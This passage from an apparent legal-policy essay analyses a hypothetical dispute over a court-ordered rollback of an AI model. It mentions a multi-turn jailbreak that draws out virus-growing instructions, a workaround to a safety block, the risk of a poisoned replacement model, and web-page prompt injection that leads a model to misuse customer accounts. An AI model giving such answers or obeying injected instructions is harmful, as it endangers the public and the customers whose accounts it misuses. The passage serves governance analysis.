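The 90-day limit is optimistic. FTX Digital's provisional liquidation lasted a year, and Nexperia's administrator has served even longer. A judge can also amend any of these terms, including the ban on widening the custodian's powers, so the limits depend on later judges respecting them.

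### A rollback that may be sabotage

Suppose a lab has been selling version 8 of its model for three weeks when its board splits and a judge makes this order. On the ninth day, a Saturday, the directors who represent the controlling charity ask the custodian to withdraw version 8 and restore version 7. An outside tester has shown them that version 8 will explain how to grow a dangerous virus if the user spreads the question over a long conversation. The chief executive says the flaw is minor and accuses the charity of sabotaging the lab's best product before shareholders vote on new funding on Tuesday.

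The custodian first blocks the dangerous requests, which the order allows for 72 hours without anyone's approval. If the block worked, the rollback could wait for a proper hearing. But by lunchtime the tester has found a way around the block, and the charity files for an exception.

Rolling back a model means replacing the whole thing. In the Pentagon case, Lin accepted that engineers can't update Claude like ordinary software and have to train a new model to replace the old one. The custodian therefore needs to confirm that the file labelled version 7 is the model that customers used before, and can do so by checking it against the hash in the lab's release records. If the charity had offered a "repaired" version 8 that its engineers made overnight, the custodian would have had no earlier record to check it against, and it might contain changes that a day of testing would miss. The government's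 lawyers feared this kind of poisoned replacement, and the custodian should refuse it. The original version 8 stays in storage so that engineers can restore it later.

The court's expert runs the lab's own tests from before the dispute, along with questions from each side. The results might show that each version is safer in one respect. For example, version 8 might give dangerous answers in 24 of 200 long conversations, compared with 3 for version 7. But hidden instructions on web pages might cause version 7 to misuse customers' accounts in 30 of 200 tests, compared with 6 for version 8.

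The judge could reasonably order the rollback for 72 hours and switch off web browsing on version 7 in the meantime. Money can make up for most of the harm to the lab, but nobody can take back instructions for growing a virus once they are out. If the lab earned as much as Anthropic and lost a tenth of its revenue during the rollback, three days would cost it about $27 million, which the charity should promise to pay if its evidence turns out to be false. The judge doesn't have to decide whether the charity is sincere, since it may be telling the truth about the flaw even if it is also pleased about the timing.

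The rollback wouldn't reach every user. Some customers, including the military, run copies on systems the lab can't control. The custodian can tell them about the flaw but can't make them roll back.

The case gets harder if the expert can't reproduce the tester's result in 18 hours and the judge doesn't rule by Sunday. The order then allows a reversible act if it makes the service safer. The charity will say the rollback does, and the chief executive will point out that version 7 is easier to hijack. If the judge is silent, the custodian has to decide what "safer" means before the deadline passes. If the custodian allows the rollback, it would last until Wednesday, a day after the shareholders vote.

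The judge can at least postpone the vote to the following week, which takes much less technical knowledge than ruling on the models. The delay gains the charity little if it raised the alarm to influence the vote, and gives the expert more time to find the flaw if the alarm is real.
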